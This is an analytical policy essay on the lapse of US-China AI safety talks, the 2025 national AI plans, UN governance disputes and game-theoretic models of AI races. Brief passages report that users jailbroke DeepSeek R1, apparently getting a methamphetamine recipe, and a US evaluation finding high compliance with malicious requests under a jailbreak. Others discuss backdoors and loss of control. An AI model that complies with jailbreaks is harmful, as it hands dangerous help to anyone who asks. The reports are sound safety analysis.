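Biden's AI talks with China depended on a few people. Sullivan and Wang had set up the talks, and Chhabra, of the National Security Council, and Center, of the State Department, had led the US delegation. Sullivan, Wang's counterpart, left when the administration changed. Asia Society reports that Center's post at the State Department did not survive the transition.

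The AI talks were also less established than some other contacts. Reuters notes that working groups on economic and financial issues had met regularly since September 2023, whereas the AI delegations had met once. In such a new dialogue, somebody has to propose the next meeting, agree the agenda with the other side and persuade several agencies to send people. Asia Society points out that the leadership of American agencies turns over heavily when administrations change. China's foreign ministry had no comparable handover, so it could have been ready for a second round while nobody in Washington was assigned to arrange one.

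In April 2025, three months into Trump's new term, outsiders treated the future of the AI talks with China as an open question. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published that month by Sandia, an American national laboratory, notes that the administration had not yet indicated whether it planned to continue them. In *America First Meets Safety First*, published the same month, Brundage and Werner (2025) were still urging Trump to strike an "AI deal" with Beijing, which they thought could define his legacy.

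*AI Safety in China* describes the gap in direct engagement as a two-year freeze. About eight months of that gap, counted from the Geneva talks, fell under Biden. The two governments still agreed on the Lima sentence in those months, but the regular dialogue was already stalling before Trump took office.

### DeepSeek and the Paris summit

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, just as the new administration was starting work. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. In December 2024, Just Security had judged DeepSeek's reasoning model a real challenger to OpenAI's o1 on a range of tests.

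A strong Chinese model could have been an argument for talks. Just Security reported that users could easily jailbreak R1, or get it to ignore its safety rules, and that one had apparently obtained a detailed recipe for methamphetamine. If Chinese models were close to the frontier and anyone could download them, Americans had reason to care how well those models resisted misuse.

Governments responded mainly to concerns about data security. Several countries restricted DeepSeek's chatbot after reports that it collected user data and kept it on insecure servers in China (Garver 2025, *Vance stakes claim to US leadership in AI*). R1 also made the American lead look smaller, which strengthened the argument against slowing down for safety. This seems likely to have hardened attitudes in Washington, though R1's effect is hard to separate from views the Commission had already expressed in November.

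World leaders met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the third international AI summit. The first two, in Britain and South Korea, had focused on safety. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, France shifted the focus to adoption and investment, and more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries. China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, and the United States sent Vice President JD Vance, who gave his first speech abroad.

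Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller rivals. He also promised an AI action plan that would avoid an "overly precautionary" approach to regulation, and the administration published the plan that July.

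Vance also criticised authoritarian governments, accusing some of them of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to block their access to AI that could threaten Americans, and said that countries that worked with such regimes were chaining themselves to "an authoritarian master". Garver notes that Vance did not name China but seemed to be warning other countries against the kind of collaboration that Zhang was offering in Paris. Zhang had said that China was willing to share its discoveries in AI.

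Most of Vance's complaints were about European technology laws, and he did not discuss the Geneva talks. But someone who believes that safety rules protect big companies, and that partnership with authoritarian governments is never worthwhile, has little reason to want a safety dialogue with Beijing.

The American refusal to sign the summit's declaration is weaker evidence than the speech, because the declaration had little to do with safety. China and the European Union were among 61 countries and blocs that signed it, while the United States and Britain declined. The headline of Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) makes this sound like a rejection of AI safety, but CSIS describes a short text about access to AI, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. Washington reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and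 its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Some of the people most worried about AI also disliked the declaration. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text too vague. Britain complained that the text did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. A government could therefore refuse to sign and still be willing to discuss loss of control.

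Werbach wrote in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (November 2025) that the administration was aggressively dismissing global governance of AI. But Just Security had observed that Trump has long preferred one-on-one deals to international institutions, so he might have disliked the multilateral format used in Paris without objecting to two-government talks like those in Geneva.

### The safety institutes

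The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in the same week as the Commission's report. Its members are government bodies that study and test advanced models, and Just Security counts the meeting among the Biden administration's achievements. China was not a member, although it had taken part in the earlier summits and planned to attend the one in Paris. Tech Policy Press' *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* warned that shutting China out of dialogue completely could harm AI safety worldwide. It also predicted that Trump, who saw China as the main threat to American dominance in AI, would tighten restrictions on Chinese access to chips and computing power.

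China's absence from the network therefore dates from the Biden administration. It mattered because the Geneva talks had been short of technical experts, and the network would have been an obvious place for American and Chinese experts to meet regularly without diplomats.

Around the time of the Paris summit, China announced a body that CSIS calls its answer to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, though it works somewhat differently from the American and British ones. China thus gained a possible counterpart to the American institute just as that institute's future came into doubt. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and rumours were widespread in Paris that the Americans would soon drop the word "safety" too. The Trump administration later renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

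The institute's new name fits Vance's speech, but its work continued. Asia Society reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let the institute evaluate advanced models. The renaming probably harmed the dialogue with China less than the loss of the State Department post did, because the institute had never been in charge of the talks.

### What came up in Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after months of trade conflict. Earlier that year, Trump had announced tariffs of 145% on Chinese goods and then retreated. That autumn, China issued what Sullivan, writing in Arab News, called "extreme" new export controls on rare earths, which are critical for making microchips.

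The two presidents spent most of the meeting on these disputes. Fortune (2025) reported that average American tariffs on Chinese goods would fall from 57% to 47%, and that the two sides had extended a truce on steeper increases. They also agreed to keep working against the fentanyl trade. According to Michigan Public (2025), China would start buying American soybeans again and suspend its new rare-earth limits for a year, while the United States would relax some of its own export restrictions.

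AI came up partly as a trade issue. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed sales of computer chips and that China would talk to Nvidia, the American chipmaker, about buying them. DW reported that Trump did not expect the sales to include Nvidia's top-tier Blackwell chips.

The Chinese side also mentioned AI as a field for cooperation. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should be "partners and friends". MLex's *Xi, Trump agree to deepen economic ties, advance trade consensus* (2025) summarises the official Chinese account as saying that they agreed to expand exchanges in areas such as AI and anti-money laundering. "Exchanges" could mean almost anything, from joint research to fraud-detection software. When Michigan Public reported on the meeting, the White House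 had not yet released a full readout that might have clarified this.

AI safety may have come up in private, but the public accounts suggest it was at most a minor subject. The Chinese wording from Busan resembles Beijing's line from Woodside, which led to the Geneva meeting within six months, but nothing had come of the Busan line by the end of 2025.

### Four explanations for the silence

Of the possible reasons the talks lapsed, the administration's dislike of safety regulation at home is the best documented. On his first day in office, Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Garver reports. According to Just Security, that order had called for the United States to promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". Vance then explained the new attitude in Paris. Neither act ended the dialogue with China, which rested on an agreement between two presidents,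 and a government can leave its own companies unregulated while still exchanging warnings with a rival. But Sullivan directly connects the Trump team's laissez-faire view of AI with its lack of interest in the talks.

Distrust of China is also well documented in the Commission's report and Vance's speech. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, described its effect on diplomacy in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Just before the May 2026 summit, he saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they believed in a "winner-takes-all race". His remark is the most direct evidence from this period that race framing discourages talks, although he was describing other people's reasoning.

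This explanation does not fit Trump himself well. Sullivan told The Wire China that Trump sees China in economic terms and that the broader technology competition does not register with him. Sullivan had expected the new administration to keep refining the chip controls and was surprised when it loosened them. A president who lets China buy more powerful American chips is probably not avoiding talks because he fears losing a race. Distrust among officials and in Congress may have kept anyone from proposing a second round, but it does not explain why Trump showed no interest.

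Just Security expected the administration's hawkishness to hinder an agreement. There was no agreement in 2025, but the president was less hawkish than most people had expected, so the forecast may deserve only partial credit. The scenario Just Security considered less likely, in which security worries push Trump towards a deal, has looked more plausible since May 2026, when he returned to talks after alarm over a new American AI model.

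The crowded trade agenda is well documented, but there is little evidence that it caused the AI talks to lapse. Reports from Busan show what the presidents spent their time on, but not that either side wanted to discuss AI safety and ran out of time. The timing also weakens this explanation, because by Sullivan's account Trump's team was already uninterested during the transition, before the tariff fight began. Trade may have prolonged the lapse by occupying the few senior people who dealt with Beijing, but the trade negotiations later led to the 2026 dialogue.

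The evidence for the loss of staff is Asia Society's account of the posts that disappeared. But the administration could have appointed new people if it had wanted a second round. In 2026 it gave the talks to Bessent, whose staff Asia Society describes as small and whose department has not traditionally been a major player in AI, so missing staff can't have been an insurmountable obstacle. Lack of interest in AI risk was probably the main cause. The loss of the posts made it easy for the dialogue to lapse, because nobody in the new government was responsible for continuing it and Trump's team never had to make a formal decision about the talks.

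## The American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025

Six months into Trump's term, with no official AI talks in sight, both governments published AI plans. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July under the title "Winning the Race". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) followed three days later at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Beijing had probably drafted most of its plan before it saw the American one.

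The American plan consists mainly of instructions to federal departments, while the Chinese plan is an appeal to other governments. Neither plan proposes talks between the two countries.

| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" |
| The rival | China in three places, unnamed "adversaries" in many more | No country by name |
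| Safety research | A defence research programme on understanding and controlling AI | More money to "enhance the interpretability, transparency, and safety of AI" |
| Testing | Government tests of frontier models for help with cyberattacks and weapons | "a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" |
| International bodies | Too many have backed "burdensome regulations" | The United Nations "as the main channel" |
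| Who should act | Named federal agencies | "We", meaning all countries |

### What the White House meant by winning

The American plan opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this with the space race. Marco Rubio signed it as Trump's national security adviser, the post Sullivan held when he set up the Geneva talks. The other signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and David Sacks, his AI adviser.

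America's AI Action Plan describes winning the AI race mostly in terms of adoption. It says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It therefore aims to have other countries build on American chips, models and applications. The plan never mentions AGI, although the USCC had urged Congress eight months earlier to race for it.

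The American plan names China in passages on censorship in Chinese models, electricity supply and international bodies. The White House admits that China has expanded its power grid quickly while American capacity has stagnated. Most of the other hostile passages refer to "adversaries", whom the White House wants to stop from getting advanced chips.

### Safety work in a plan about winning

Five months after Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, the White House acknowledged in its AI plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It recommended a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced technology, on interpretability (explaining why a model produced a particular output), control (keeping an AI system within limits) and robustness (making a system hard to fool).

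The White House justifies this work by saying that armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. An official who cares only about beating China could accept that reason, and the research would still help prevent loss of control. But the plan doesn't discuss loss of control as a danger in its own right, so the case for the work could weaken if commanders decided a model was predictable enough for their purposes.

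The plan addresses misuse more directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with developers to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. Cybersecurity officials would add AI failures to their instructions for responding to incidents. The plan sets no budgets for these recommendations, but it names the agencies responsible.

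The White House reasons in its plan that because America leads, the risks in its own models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan uses this point only to justify American defences, but it could also be an argument for talking to Beijing. If the White House is right, American testers would often discover a danger months before Chinese developers ran into it, and a warning might protect both countries.

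The American plan also directs the Center to search Chinese models for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) and to publish findings on how closely they follow Communist Party "talking points". This would make such an exchange awkward, because Chinese engineers who met the Center's staff to compare safety tests would be meeting the people assigned to investigate their products.

### What China offered, and what it stood to gain

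The tenth of the Chinese plan's thirteen points is about safety. In it, China calls for timely risk assessments, for stricter handling of riskier systems, and for governments to share information about AI threats and prepare emergency responses. In the twelfth, it suggests that countries could recognise each other's safety assessments. These proposals are compatible with the American recommendations, and the one on sharing information resembles the incident channel of 2026. They are also vaguer than the American ones, with no deadlines, no tasks for particular agencies, and no mention of weapons.

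Just Security points out that Beijing avoided naming the United States or any other country. But in the second point of its plan, Beijing asked countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", and the most obvious such barriers were American export controls.

The cooperative language also serves Chinese interests in other ways. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* argues that the Chinese leadership sees governance through the United Nations as a chance to weaken American leadership and win goodwill. Standards that every country has to agree on would reduce the influence of the country with the strongest companies. The Chinese plan also encourages leading AI countries to build infrastructure and joint laboratories in developing ones. A government that got its data centre and its engineers' training from China would probably find it easiest to buy Chinese models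 too.

The offer may still be sincere. CSIS notes that China had taken much the same position since the first AI summit in 2023, so it did not start supporting the UN to exploit Trump's absence. Washington also sought influence, and did so more openly. It offered its technology to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance" and suggested using tariffs to bring partners' export rules into line. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* criticizes the American plan for treating partners largely as potential customers or obstacles. A better test of China's sincerity would be whether it shares safety findings that embarrass its own companies, which its plan does not require.

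Both governments promoted open models, a policy that makes safety harder. The White House valued these models because they could become global standards, and China because they lower the cost of innovation for everyone. China also called for safety guidelines for open-source communities. Still, each government would find it hard to ask the other to restrict a type of model that both were promoting.

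### American statements at the United Nations

On 24 September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control and global governance of AI. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, he also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had told the same meeting that scientists still do not know how to design AI that will always follow instructions.

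Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, asked for consensus on global rules and condemned "high fences around a small yard", the phrase Xi had used in Lima to attack American technology restrictions. The next day the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every country. American officials did not attend, and CSIS describes the United States as the only country to object.

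This went further than the July plan, in which the White House told diplomats to use America's position in international bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". That is difficult to do without taking part in them. CSIS thinks that Kratsios's remarks showed a resolve to reduce the role of such bodies altogether, and that the American withdrawal left a leadership gap that China seemed ready to fill.

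Trump himself was less consistent. In his own UN speech that September, he announced that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, called the declaration unexpected and urged the treaty's members to use it. The proposal would not limit AI itself, but it does show that Trump would sponsor international work on a catastrophic risk if he could present it as his own initiative.

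The United States objected more to the UN's involvement than to cooperation itself. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, it called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" but said it was ready to engage with other countries to foster innovation. That left room for a bilateral dialogue like the one of 2026. Kratsios's dismissal of existential risk was a bigger obstacle, because it rejected part of what such a dialogue would cover.

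The US position on international institutions barely changed over the next year. AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios repeated the "totally" worded rejection at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By June the administration seemed slightly more open to cooperating on safety. Jacob Helberg, a former USCC member who had become an under secretary of state, was still "highly skeptical of supranational bodies", but he described a conversation about working with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings). Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that this conversation was with allies and that the administration had not decided what to do.

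In July 2026 the UN dialogue held its first full session, in Geneva. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters, the United States warned at the session that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality.

### China's new organisation in Shanghai

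On the day China published its plan, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. They included China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and ten African countries. Chinese commentators celebrated partnerships with "28 nations" that month, probably referring to the signatories other than China.

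The following day, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he describes the organisation as China's answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended, called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. Guterres's presence helped Beijing present it as an addition to the UN system rather than a rival.

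The organisation's membership has since grown. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that China was the first country to ratify it and that 38 countries had become founding members. The spokesperson said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills and capacity in the Global South.

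The founding agreement promises AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but the organisation looks better suited to spreading AI than to making frontier models safe. Analysts cited by TNW see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. Few of its members could test a frontier model, and the organisation gives China no way to exchange warnings with Washington. It does help China in the adoption race. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as speaking for countries that "are being left behind in the AI race", so Beijing benefits from talk of a race even though its own plan avoids the word.

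### Are they running the same race?

Many people think America is trying to build AGI while China is trying to put AI to work. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, argued for the Chinese half of this view in June 2026. According to Asia Times, he said that China's advantage "was never about building the largest model" but lay in its many factories and cost-conscious business owners. A factory that raises its yield by one percentage point makes more money immediately, regardless of who has the best chatbot. Zhu expected the firms that install factory systems and retrain workers to earn more than the firms that make the models.

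Zhu also sees the difference in investment, with American investors betting on a handful of leading model companies and Chinese investors funding applications and industry. Sullivan's impression that Chinese leaders were less "AGI-pilled" than Americans is consistent with Zhu's account. If this view is right, the two countries are in separate races and both could win.

The reply is that Chinese labs trail at the frontier because they lack chips and money, and that officials have presented this as a choice. Remler, the former State Department official, argued that chips were holding the labs back, and Chinese companies' conduct supports him. According to Asia Times, American controls led Chinese companies to get Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies, and to train models in South-East Asian data centres. Companies content to install existing models in factories would have had less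 reason to do this.

Zhu's point about capital fits this reply as well as it fits his own view. Investors may prefer factories because the returns are quicker, but a lab that can't raise money for a larger model hasn't chosen to stay small. Chinese state media also treat the frontier as important. In July 2026 Global Times boasted that models from Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI were "going toe-to-toe" with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

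Both views are probably right about different people. The Chinese government seems to prioritise deployment, which takes up far more of its plan than frontier research does. Some of the country's leading labs want to build the most capable models they can, but shortages hold them back. The best evidence would be how the labs used chips if they had plenty of them. Training larger models with most of them would support Remler's view, while running existing models for more customers would support Zhu's.

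In its plan, the White House called slow adoption by large organisations the main bottleneck in AI and recommended a "try-first" culture. It asked for the most powerful systems in the world, but also for leadership in applying them. The popular view of America as a country set on AGI therefore also has problems, since it fits the USCC's recommendation and some American companies better than it fits this plan. Trump said in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", without explaining what winning would involve.

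### How far apart the models are

The size of the gap depends on what the testers compare. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

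The Center also tested whether the models would comply with plainly malicious requests. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This is arguably the more useful result for a safety dialogue, because a slightly weaker model that helps almost anyone who asks could do more damage than the leading model. A developer could also reduce this weakness without losing its place in the race.

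These results are limited because the Center is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in American technology sales, and because companies in both countries have since replaced the models. Fudan University's estimate of a 2.7% American lead in March 2026 does not show that the gap has closed, because both the models and the methods changed.

By July 2026, Asia Times was describing the latest Chinese models as able to match ChatGPT and Claude on key benchmarks. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, also saw China catching up. But benchmark scores can make two models look closer than they are. Once both solve nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show which could handle harder work. A lab that distilled its model from an American model's outputs may also match that model on familiar tasks but still be unable to produce the next advance alone.

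So the evidence supports an American lead that is small on many public tests and of uncertain size on the hardest work.

### Negotiating without a shared finish line

Suppose Washington proposed that neither country train a model above a certain size until outside experts had tested its predecessor. If Zhu is right about China's aims, Beijing would lose little by agreeing, and most of the burden would fall on American companies. If Remler is right, Chinese labs would see the rule as keeping them in second place just as they were catching up. If Beijing refused, American negotiators would not know whether it wanted the larger models for itself or simply saw no need for the rule.

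Chinese proposals meet a similar problem. Beijing sees an offer to share computing power and training with poorer countries as development aid, but officials in Washington who want the world to run on American technology will see it as a sales campaign. Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of Washington. Before the September 2026 talks, the columnist Chen Xia wrote that it wanted global AI rules that would lock other nations into permanent disadvantage. The charge is odd, because the US government had spent a year rejecting global AI rules, and it suggests that neither side puts much trust in what the other says in public.

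The disagreement also affects how urgent the talks seem. A government that expects AGI within a few years has reason to seek limits on frontier models now, while one that expects decades of gradual adoption will prefer to discuss the social problems that the Tsinghua researchers had in mind before Geneva, so each could accuse the other of avoiding the main issue.

The US and China could cooperate on some things without settling any of this. Both plans call for better testing, research into why models behave as they do, and ways to respond when AI systems fail. A Chinese factory owner and an American lab director both need to know if an AI agent has started breaking into other companies' networks, whatever they think future agents will be able to do. An agreement to share such warnings would be useful in either an AGI race or an adoption race, and wouldn't require either country to slow down.

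## Does calling it a race make cooperation harder?

Critics of race framing think it discourages cooperation and safety work, although being in a race is no obvious reason for two countries to refuse to exchange warnings about dangerous AI. They argue that talk of a race makes the rival seem more threatening and less trustworthy, which makes cooperating with it politically riskier. A senator who proposed sharing safety tests with Beijing, for example, might face advertisements about handing China the lead. On this view, politicians then avoid talks, and they and their countries' companies put less effort into safety for fear of falling behind.

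Any of these steps could fail. Voters might distrust China more and still want their government to talk to it, or politicians might talk tough in public and send negotiators anyway.

### A mathematical model of racing

The claim that rivalry leads to carelessness has the most exact theory behind it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

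A team that builds a safe AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but consider a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen s, the follower has two options:

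- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and can expect a payoff of just under s − D.

The follower does better by overtaking if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore take precautions up to D/e, but if it takes more, the follower will risk overtaking. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses s = min(1, D/e), the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

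A lead of 0.2 is equivalent to a fifth of the difference between taking no precautions and taking full precautions. The table shows the risk of disaster for leads of 0.2 and 0.4.

| Enmity (e) | Risk with a lead of 0.2 | Risk with a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% |

Critics of race framing can use these numbers because the risk falls as enmity falls within each column, but so can supporters of American dominance, since the rows show that a longer lead gives the leader time to be careful.

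However, the risk depends only on the ratio of the lead (D) to enmity (e), so a policy that lengthens the lead may not reduce the risk if it also makes the rival more hostile. If export controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 60%. The Chinese protests in Geneva suggest that this is a real possibility, though nobody can measure enmity on such a scale.

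### The model's other results, and what it omits

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated average risks for teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the race is safer. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous.

Their most surprising result is that information about capabilities increases the danger. With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity, their formulas give an average risk of 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows every team's capability. With five teams, the risks are 80% and 83%. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions, while teams without this information have to choose a level of safety that suits the average case.

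This could be an argument against some kinds of safety talks. If American and Chinese experts compared their best models and found them nearly equal, both countries might hurry. But an exchange about accidents or testing methods doesn't have to reveal who is ahead, and public leaderboards already give both sides a rough idea. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

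The teams in the model cannot talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work. Enmity is a fixed number, although diplomacy is partly meant to reduce it. The authors recommend building trust, merging projects and agreeing to leave the dangerous equilibrium, but they don't model how teams would do any of this. The model also leaves out domestic politics, including Congress, elections and corporate lobbying, so it can't show whether race framing makes cooperation politically harder.

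The model also assumes that every team understands the danger. According to American accounts, the Chinese delegates in Geneva treated runaway AI as an academic matter. A trailing team that thinks disaster is unlikely will be more willing to take risks than the formula implies.

### Would each side hold back if the other did?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it believes the other will, and races only if it expects the other to race. They think people mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does.

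In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the printed table swaps these last two figures, which would contradict the definition in the text.)

These payoffs determine how much trust restraint would need. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 1/2. Race framing could therefore do harm by lowering p, especially where states see only a modest benefit in mutual restraint.

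*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a more recent model that also has two possible outcomes. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a constant, slower rate. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and a more careful pace are both stable, because each firm's choice makes sense given the other's. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patience all favour the careful pace. But even very rapid progress in safety doesn't remove the racing outcome, so two firms that expect each other to race might do so even when a better outcome is available.

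Which of the two games applies depends on what a state would do if it were certain its rival had stopped. A government that expected to control superintelligence and use it to dominate the world would carry on, while one that feared losing control would be relieved to stop. Katzke and Futerman's result therefore relies on both governments taking the dangers seriously.

### The case against race framing

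Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. They warned that either might encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's announcement of ambitious national goals.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research he co-wrote). If American officials believe that Beijing is racing to AGI, they speed up their own development and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials who had been content with factory robots may then decide that they need AGI to protect themselves.

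This argument depends on China not already racing. Transformer points out that AI+, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single large project. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Published plans are imperfect evidence because they would omit a secret programme, but the data centres such a programme needs would be hard to hide.

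Critics also ask who benefits from calling AI development a race. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for Trump's AI plan, including in requests for looser copyright rules.

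All this shows that companies have a motive to exaggerate, but they could still be right, because a company can profit from a true warning. Marc Andreessen has written that "the single greatest risk of AI" is China winning global dominance. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, this view puts enmity above 1, meaning that a Chinese success would be worse than a disaster. Their model leaves out such cases. Someone who holds this view has no reason to give up any of the lead for safety.

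Katzke and Futerman take a different approach. They grant two assumptions behind the argument for racing, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then argue that on these assumptions a race is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

- *War.* A nuclear power that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.
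- *Loss of control.* An AI system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and it would probably have developed too quickly for safety methods to keep up.
- *Concentrated power.* The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

In their view, secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because China keeps up if it can steal American research and has more reason to attack if it can't.

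This is a strong reply to people who expect superintelligence to decide everything at once, but it is weak against other reasons for competing. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. According to Transformer, several of Trump's officials do not expect AGI soon, and the adoption race they want to win gives no country a reason to bomb another's data centres.

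### The case that the rivalry is real

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that superintelligence will bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to realise this eventually, and thought the free world's survival was at stake. On this view, the race would continue even if officials stopped talking about it, and they would only stop preparing for it.

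Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The democracies would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for moving towards liberal democracy. He and Aschenbrenner would rather negotiate from strength than trust Beijing to hold back.

People who favour racing often add that a lead would give a country time to make its AI safe. A country two years ahead could take a year to test its systems, but a country two weeks ahead could not. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, D represents this lead. Katzke and Futerman reply that holding such a lead would be dangerous, because China would refrain from attacking only if it thought it still had a good chance of winning the race. In a race that close, they argue, the leader would have no time to spare for testing.

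They also describe a case in which racing looks reasonable. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build one, with equally bad results for America. A government concerned with national survival would then go ahead despite the danger to everyone. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse the decision, which is why verification matters so much.

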